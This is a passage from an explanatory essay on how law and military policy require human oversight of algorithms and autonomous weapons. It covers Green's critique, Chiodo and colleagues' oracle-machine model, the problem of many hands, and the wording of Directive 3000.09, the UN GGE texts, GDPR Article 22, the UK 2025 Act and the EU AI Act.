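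He finds two flaws. First, most evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask of them. American judges, for instance, often overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, but much of the evidence suggests that they do so in harmful ways, and that they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The second flaw follows from the first. Because a human will supposedly catch the errors, officials feel safe adopting an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected, and when it fails they can blame the human.

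Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a plainly wrong match by facial recognition software. The three companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96 percent of the time. He and the companies had put it into use in a largely Black city, although researchers knew that such software was worse at recognising Black faces.

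The chief's defence has some merit, because software that is usually wrong could still provide leads if detectives really checked them. But anyone who relies on that defence has to show that detectives do check them, and Green objects that the policies don't require such evidence.

Green makes a similar point about a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court allowed judges to consult a risk score at sentencing, provided the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there's no reason to use a score if it may never change a sentence. If it may change one, he argues, the judge's presence doesn't resolve the court's doubts about the score's quality.

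Green proposes to replace human oversight with institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing. The report would have to show three things:

- The use doesn't violate basic rights. Green thinks no amount of accuracy or review could justify police use of facial recognition.
- The algorithm suits the decision. The more the decision depends on individual circumstances, and the less trustworthy the algorithm is, the smaller its role should be.
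- Any human oversight works. The agency would test it in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who will do the job, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has such a rule for surveillance technology. City departments must publish a report and get the council's approval at a public meeting.

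The proposal puts the burden on the people who choose the system, whereas in Detroit the police chief and his suppliers escaped it. But councillors may not understand the technology, a majority may approve a tool that harms a minority, and a navy can't publish everything about a gun. If an approved algorithm fails, the agency may say that the council approved it, just as the chief said that the detective checked it. Green's approach reduces this risk only if the agency remains answerable after approval for what it wrote in its report.

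### Counting the machine's questions

Chiodo and colleagues think lawmakers have been too vague about what the human in the loop contributes, and they offer a mathematical way to describe it. They borrow the "oracle machine" from computability theory, the study of what computers can calculate. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. In their model, the outside source is a person.

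A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. Permission to stop the machine doesn't count. This gives three main arrangements, which they illustrate with software that plans a car journey:

| Arrangement | Real questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None, so the person can only let the machine finish or stop it | The driver accepts or rejects a single route |
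| Endpoint action | One, and the answer is the final result | The driver picks one of several routes |
| Involved interaction | More than one, perhaps with no fixed limit | The driver and the software work out times, stops and roads together |

The definition helps expose an empty role, which might have the same screen and button as a real one. Suppose a doctor refuses to sign an insurer's denial. The doctor made a real decision if the insurer then has to pay, but was only monitoring if the claim just stops.

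Counting questions doesn't measure everything that matters about them. Twenty yes-or-no questions about a journey are mathematically equivalent to one choice from a list of 1,048,576 routes, but a driver would find only the questions useful. A person may also answer a real question carelessly.

Chiodo and colleagues generally recommend involved interaction, because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing, which turns one large black box into a chain of small ones. But they find that after a long exchange, nobody can easily tell which answer, or which step by the machine, led to a bad result. With trivial monitoring, it's easy to say that the person started the system and let its output through. Chiodo and colleagues call this an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it.

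They argue for the trade-off in words, however, and their mathematics defines neither explanation nor responsibility. An investigator with a complete record could rerun the machine with one of the person's answers changed to see what difference that answer made. This would work at least until the machine asked its next question, since nobody would know how the person would have answered it. Good records could therefore reduce the trade-off without removing it.

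The clarity of trivial monitoring can also mislead. Chiodo and colleagues classify the Uber car as trivial monitoring, and the human at the wheel was easy to identify, but it was much harder to decide how much of the blame was hers. A simple arrangement helps a prosecutor by making one person easy to identify, but it may leave the more important decisions unexamined.

### Many hands

If people who are only nominally in control are poorly placed to answer for what a system does, the alternative is to hold designers, buyers and commanders to account for their earlier judgments. But they too must be able to answer for it. After the gun shoots down the helicopter, the designer can say she warned the navy about slow-moving aircraft, the buyer can say the tests met the standard, the commander can say he followed the manual, and the manual's writer can say nobody told her about the helicopters.

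When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It is much older than learning machines, so Königs treats it separately from the responsibility gap. A standard example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The software had errors, the manufacturer tested it poorly and exaggerated its reliability, and the investigations of the first accidents were inadequate. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she had learned to ignore them. The engineers who later analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any single person, because each mistake might not have been fatal without the others.

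Whether everyone answers or no one does depends on which of the four questions is asked. Compensation has to add up to the victims' losses, so if one company pays more, another can pay less. Blame has no such fixed total, so if a designer hides a fault and a commander ignores a warning, each may deserve as much blame as if they had acted alone. There can therefore be plenty of blame when many people contribute to a harm. In cases like the Therac-25, though, each person may be guilty of something fairly small, while the harm is enormous.

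When an organisation spreads judgment over many people, decisions become harder to explain most of all, because each person knows only their own part. Before the Minab strike, an analyst's note about changes to the site never reached the official target database, and it isn't clear that anyone was responsible for making sure it did. Such an organisation needs a named person for each decision and someone who answers for how the decisions fit together.

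Without those names, judgment in advance is no better than a rubber stamp. It formally meets the tracing condition, because someone understood the system, but a victim's family could spend years looking for that person.

### Tying a name to a decision

The most direct way to assign responsibility is to make people sign. The gun's designer could sign a list of the objects it confuses, the buyer an acceptable rate of error, and the commander the limits for each period of use. Someone who has to sign is more likely to ask questions first. They may also ask for too much paperwork, or reject a system that would have saved lives, because nobody would blame them for deaths it could have prevented.

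Signing can't create every kind of responsibility. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers whether people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI through a speech act alone. A signature can plausibly commit someone to pay or to explain, but it is harder to see how it could make them blameworthy. If an official signs for a gun after the manufacturer has concealed a fault, the official has been deceived, and punishing them would only move the moral crumple zone from the ship to an office. The people who sign therefore need the same time, information and authority as a reviewer in the loop.

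Logs help to show whether a person's sign-off was meaningful. Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash to a hundredth of a second from the car's recordings. But storing and protecting such records costs money, and they can intrude on the privacy of workers and bystanders. Logs of a neural network may show its inputs and outputs without showing why it produced those outputs. Logs also tend to cover the operator more fully than anyone else. A camera inside the Uber car filmed Vasquez looking down but did not capture how managers had decided to supervise drivers. A fair record would include the minutes of the managers' meeting, the test results and the objections that managers rejected.

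Someone then has to investigate, and finding out the truth may require giving up some punishment. Wagner recommends the approach that European aviation rules call a "just culture". Front-line staff aren't punished for honest mistakes consistent with their training and experience, but they are still punished for gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. Pilots and engineers can then report errors without fearing for their jobs. However, some people who made real mistakes escape punishment, which victims may find hard to accept.

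The investigator's independence also matters. According to an author's summary published by Adam Mickiewicz University, philosophers have paid too little attention to how militaries actually assign responsibility and what incentives their commanders face. A commander who investigates an autonomous weapon may also be the person who asked for it. An outside investigator has less reason to protect the weapon, but will need access to secrets and staff who understand the technology.

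Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm its system causes, whether or not anyone was careless, so no one has to find a culprit. Suppose a $1 million improvement would reduce the chance of a $20 million accident by ten percentage points. Under strict liability, the improvement would save the company an expected $2 million in compensation, so the company has a reason to make it. If victims had to prove carelessness and only one in four could, the expected saving would fall to $500,000, and the company would be better off leaving the system as it was.

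This works only if the company can pay and the law lets victims sue it, which the law often doesn't in war. It may also discourage useful systems, or lead a rich company to treat payments for deaths as a routine expense. It gives the families no explanation, since a company that must pay regardless has little reason to reveal what went wrong.

When several organisations contributed to a harm, a court still has to decide who pays how much. Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British cases in which workers developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could prove which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. This spares any one employer from paying for everything, but a victim loses part of the money if another has gone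 bankrupt. Parliament soon changed the rule for mesothelioma so that victims could claim the full amount from any liable employer. A rule like Parliament's would better protect people harmed by AI systems, and would give a large company good reason to check whom it works with.

If a navy used all of these methods for its gun and the gun still shot down a helicopter, the crew's families would receive compensation and a credible account of what happened. The investigation might find that everyone had taken proper care. The families would then have nobody to blame, and the navy should not blame the sailor nearest the gun just to give them someone.

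## How treaties, military policy and civilian law word the requirement

A navy that buys an automatic gun and an insurer that uses software to refuse claims are both subject to rules about what humans must do. Much of what those rules require depends on a word or two, such as "appropriate", "meaningful" or "solely". Two questions help to compare them. Could an organisation comply by adding someone whose presence is only nominal, like the Cigna doctors who signed denials in batches? Could a system comply if it works too fast for human review, like the ship's gun?

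A requirement for human control protects nobody if a person with only nominal control can satisfy it. But if it is so strict that no fast system can comply, it effectively bans those systems, which may be right for drones that hunt people but would leave a ship undefended.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It requires the armed forces to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 version used the same phrase, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for missing a chance to clarify it.

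Taken alone, that sentence would allow a human who has control in name only. It concerns design, so a weapon complies if it lets an operator exercise judgment, whether or not the operator does. A fast gun could comply too, because the sentence mentions commanders as well as operators, and a commander can decide beforehand when to switch it on.

Other parts of the directive are more demanding. Testers must have sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions off. An inspector could check most of these requirements more easily than the term "appropriate".

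The directive requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before the armed forces receive it. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or environment requires another review. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people in them against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt from these reviews if they target objects rather than people. The exemption covers roughly the cases in which nobody could approve each shot, because the attack comes too fast (a latency limit) or involves too many targets (a volume limit). Exempt weapons still require an operator on the loop.

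Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are also exempt from the senior review if they have no autonomous mode. The exemption sets no minimum time for selecting a target. A developer who wants to avoid the review therefore has a reason to add an operator who confirms each target, even if the operator has only 20 seconds to do it. However, the department expects officials to document why a weapon is exempt.

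The 2023 directive was still the policy when the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This is stronger than the directive's main sentence, because the department would have to make sure that people use their judgment, not only that they have the opportunity to. The department would still decide what "appropriate" means, and the requirement would bind it only if the bill became law.

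### Why the United States objects to "control"

American diplomats have long preferred "judgment" to "control". The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) quotes their argument that a focus on control "would obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges". They also argue that no single level of human judgment suits every situation, since a computer may perform some functions better than a person.

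A 2018 US working paper for the UN weapons talks gave an example that resembles the light-bulb operator. Someone who controls every aspect of a weapon may still exercise little judgment if they approve the strikes it recommends by reflex. Conversely, a commander who launches a homing missile may exercise a lot of judgment even though they can't steer it afterwards.

The example is a good objection to control in the narrow sense of having one's hands on the machine, a sense that supporters of meaningful human control also reject. But "control" also covers the ability to stop a weapon when the facts change, which "judgment" may leave out. A commander could think carefully before launching a drone that nobody can recall for a week. The directive's requirements about switching functions off suggest that the Pentagon wants some control too.

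American allies use different terms. The Cove, an Australian army site, quotes a 2024 British rule that calls for "appropriate human oversight", while wider British doctrine commits Britain to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles refer to appropriate judgment and care and to clear human responsibility. An officer in a joint operation might have to meet several of these standards at once, and none specifies how long to spend on a target.

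### The UN draft of December 2025

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they told a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) to draw up elements of an international instrument, but did not decide whether it would be binding.

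By December 2025 the experts had a detailed draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). They combined the two disputed words and wrote that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to make sure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. The draft recommended that states:

- have a human assess the legal obligations, and place the weapon under a responsible chain of command
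- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects
- prevent the weapon from changing its mission significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during use
- make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable itself
- keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects

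A person who is only nominally in control would not satisfy these measures. The light-bulb operator cannot anticipate the weapon's effects, and the draft elsewhere asked states to train operators, give them understandable controls and reduce automation bias. The ship's gun could satisfy the measures if its commander set sensible limits, since none of them requires a person to approve each shot. A drone that searches for enemy soldiers would fail them because it would target people.

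Under the draft's definition, a weapon remains autonomous even if a human has set the parameters of its targets. This also excluded the defence the British government offered in 2013, when a minister said that someone always sets a weapon's parameters.

The draft stated that human judgment and control "is needed", but it introduced the measures with "should", so a state could accept the principle and treat all the measures as advice. The experts had also agreed that no part of the draft would be final until the whole text was.

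### What the experts kept and lost

On the second-to-last day of the final session, in September 2026, the Dutch chair circulated a revised report that left out a paragraph on making and acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. He explains in the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it is treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum basis and warned that cutting it further could endanger the whole package.

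*US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a report that American and Russian diplomats revised the text intensively in the last 15 hours and also deleted a requirement that AI weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (NV, 2026) traces the story to the Washington Post, which had three sources and some of the documents. Both articles depend on the same reporting, so they are not independent evidence.

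If the report is right, the deletion matters because the words the diplomats removed describe a condition for the best alternative to a human in the loop. That alternative replaces approval of each shot with a judgment made in advance, and whoever makes that judgment has to be able to predict what the weapon will do.

The experts adopted the report by consensus on 4 September and kept a fairly broad description of the weapons it covers. According to Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), this description covers any combination of weapons and technology that is "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human operator, resulting in loss of life. An earlier draft had required the components to be functionally integrated. Sari thinks the new wording might include a loose network of sensors and software whose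 membership changes from one attack to the next. States might then have to legally review equipment that isn't a weapon by itself.

The word "capable" closes one loophole by covering any weapon that can attack by itself, even if its owner usually makes a human approve each shot, as with the South Korean sentry robot that had an automatic mode. In a United Nations transcript from the last evening, the chair also says that a system's purpose doesn't matter. The ship's gun therefore seems to be covered, since it could kill a helicopter's crew even though the navy bought it to hit missiles. Another loophole remains, because a system that cannot fire until an officer clicks appears to fall outside the description, however little the officer knows.

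The text still referred to human judgment and control that evening, but states did not agree on what those terms meant. Turkey said it would join the consensus on the understanding that they created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control at every phase. It also opposed using the experts' work as a step towards a binding agreement. A supporter of a treaty could accept the same paragraph and see it as the start of a new rule.

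### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Supporters of a treaty thought states could negotiate from even the weaker report. In September 2025, Brazil had spoken for 42 states that considered the draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations", and Automated Decision Research later counted more than 70 in favour (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Human Rights Watch judged that the adopted text did not reflect all the progress made, but still urged states to begin negotiating at the convention's Review Conference in November (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

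At the conference, seven states led the push for a binding protocol: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. These governments argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for targeting decisions made by machines.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. It had already voted against a UN resolution on military AI, saying the resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Russia also voted against the resolution. At the conference, Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons and cited its 2024 working paper, in which it had called for balancing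 humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate shrank during the last two days. Løvold clearly favours a treaty, but his account of the changes is specific:

| Stage | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify existing law |
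| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss presidency called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

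States now have a mandate to write a single instrument, but any state can still block the result, and the text may be only advisory. For at least two years, then, each country's armed forces will mostly decide for themselves how much human judgment is enough.

### Decisions based "solely" on a machine

Civilian law has had longer to deal with token human reviewers. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Examples include refusing a loan or dismissing a worker. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain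 human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

European data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, under which any click by an employee would exempt a decision. In their 2018 guidance, they wrote that organisations cannot escape the rule by fabricating human involvement. They require reviewers to have real authority and competence, and wrote that a reviewer should consider all the relevant data.

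In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the same idea to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that employees on a specialist risk team had made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges disagreed because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, or that anyone had spoken to the drivers first. They concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied.

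The ruling put the burden of proof on Uber, which has the evidence. A driver cannot know how long an employee in another country looked at the file. The ruling also shows that the law can treat a decision as made "solely" by a machine even when an employee took part, if the employee contributed very little.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and a bank then refused the person credit. SCHUFA could say that it only supplied a number, and the bank could say that its own staff decided. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might have nobody to turn to, because the bank might be unable to explain the score and SCHUFA would not have made a decision.

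This closes a gap left by the Uber ruling. The Amsterdam judges looked at the people who were supposed to review the machine, whereas the Luxembourg court looked at how much the final decision depended on the machine's output. The Luxembourg approach can be hard to apply, because a careful loan officer who reads every file may still agree with an accurate score 95 percent of the time. Her agreement alone doesn't show whether she is relying on the score or reaching the same answer independently. A court would need to know what she read and what happened in the other 5 percent of cases.

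### Britain's statutory test

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The provisions took effect in February 2026.

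Putting "meaningful" in the statute makes it harder to argue that clicking to approve a decision is enough. The words "in the taking of the decision" also exclude a person who only handles complaints afterwards. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers may make regulations that specify when involvement counts, which could make the test clearer or much easier to pass.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, describes the reviewer's role more concretely in its AI guidance, which it has been revising for the new law. Reviewers should take an active part, weigh the recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. This covers most of the conditions for a reviewer's presence to be more than nominal, but an employer could still comply on paper while giving reviewers too little time.

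The same Act made full automation easier. Organisations may now take most significant decisions by machine alone if they inform people, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The change gives organisations less reason to pretend that a human made the decision, though critics may see it as a loss of protection.

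### What a token reviewer is worth

The incentive is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a lender makes 100,000 decisions a year, and the law requires it to offer a proper review on request unless a human took part in the original decision. Suppose also that 5 percent of applicants would ask for one, the same share of patients that Cigna expected to appeal. The lender has three options:

| Arrangement | Staff time per year |
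|---|---|
| An employee spends two seconds approving each decision | 56 hours |
| An employee spends 15 minutes reviewing each decision | 25,000 hours |
| The machine decides alone, and an employee spends 30 minutes on each of 5,000 requests | 2,500 hours |

If any human involvement exempts the lender from the rule, the two-second click takes by far the least time. Nobody gets a proper review, and the lender can tell applicants that a person made the decision. If only meaningful involvement counts, the click no longer exempts the lender. The lender will probably automate openly, because that takes a tenth of the time of reviewing every application, and 5,000 applicants will each get half an hour of a person's attention.

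A strict definition may therefore reduce the number of people in the loop, but those who remain would do more good. However, the other 95,000 applicants get no human review, and some will have been wrongly refused without realising it. Review on request also comes too late for decisions that nobody can undo, such as a military strike.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for these listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Neither the Act nor the GDPR governs systems used only for military purposes.

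Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

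A Cigna doctor without the patient's file would struggle to meet these requirements, because the doctor could not interpret the output properly. But the Act sets no minimum time for a review, and people who know about automation bias can still be subject to it. Its requirement that oversight be effective will help only if regulators ask for evidence, such as how many planted errors the overseers catch. Green's proposal would have required agencies to produce such evidence before using an algorithm.

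A very fast system can comply with Article 14, which lets the form of oversight vary with the system's risks, autonomy and context. A human on the loop will often be enough. The Act is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A second reviewer might prevent a wrongful arrest like the one in Detroit, so the exception covers uses where the safeguard could matter most.

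The Act also creates an incentive to add a human. A system on the high-risk list is exempt from the requirements if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a preparatory task for a human assessment. This exemption makes sense for software that sorts documents by date, but a developer might also call a ranking of job applicants "preparatory" because a manager makes the final choice. The Act partly prevents this by always treating a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people.

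### How the wordings compare

| Rule | Would a nominal human be enough? | Could a system too fast for review comply? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Under its main sentence, yes; its testing and design rules are stricter | Yes, and some defensive weapons avoid senior review |
| Senate draft for 2027 | Probably not, because personnel must exercise judgment | Yes, if judgment in advance counts |
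| UN draft of December 2025 | Not if states follow the recommended measures | Yes, within limits on targets, area, time and number |
| GDPR Article 22 | No, according to the Amsterdam court | Only under an exception, usually with human review on request |
| UK Act of 2025 | No, but "meaningful" is undefined | Usually, with human review on request |
| AI Act Article 14 | Probably not, though it sets no minimum time | Usually, if people can monitor and stop it |

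None of these rules requires a human to approve every decision of every system, and they generally leave room for fast machines. They are less effective at ruling out arrangements in which a person is present but controls nothing.

### The case for flexible wording, and against it

Words like "appropriate" and "meaningful" are useful because no fixed procedure suits every machine. A rule requiring 20 minutes of review for each target would be sensible for a building but absurd for a missile. According to the Lieber Institute article, states told the UN in 2024 that they wanted humans to retain the ability to change a weapon's mission and to interrupt it, among other things. A strict list of such requirements might forbid munitions that cannot be called back once activated, even though it is relatively easy to identify who activated them. The same list might allow a complicated planning system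 with a stop button, in which it is much harder to tell who decided what.

Vague wording also helps states agree, as it did when the phrase "meaningful human control" first spread. The experts in Geneva only postponed the disagreement between Turkey and the treaty's supporters by not insisting on a precise definition of control, but the two sides could hardly have adopted the same report otherwise.

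The more serious objection is that flexible wording lets organisations judge their own compliance. If the Pentagon considers 20 seconds appropriate, outsiders can criticise the decision but have no agreed standard for showing that it broke the rule. Pressure to go faster will tend to shape what commanders consider appropriate. Cigna could likewise have called its doctors' involvement meaningful, since a denial required their signatures.

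Vague words have worked better in European data protection law because courts interpret them, rather than the companies they bind. Uber's drivers could take the company to court, and the judges could ask what its reviewers knew and did. Each ruling makes the next dispute more predictable. Soldiers and civilians on a battlefield rarely have a comparable way to challenge a decision. A navy's own lawyers and senior officers decide whether the human role is appropriate, and much of the evidence is secret.

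One compromise would keep the flexible phrase but require an organisation to write down, before it uses a system, what the phrase means for that system. For the ship's gun, the navy might specify which operating limits the commander must set and how often to renew them. For insurance claims, the company might specify that a doctor must read the patient's file before refusing payment. An auditor could then check the organisation's records against its definition. Military auditors would need access to secret information. Organisations might also promise very little so that they could easily comply, but a company would find it difficult to call a review meaningful if it had to write that the review takes 1.2 seconds and doesn't include reading the patient's file.
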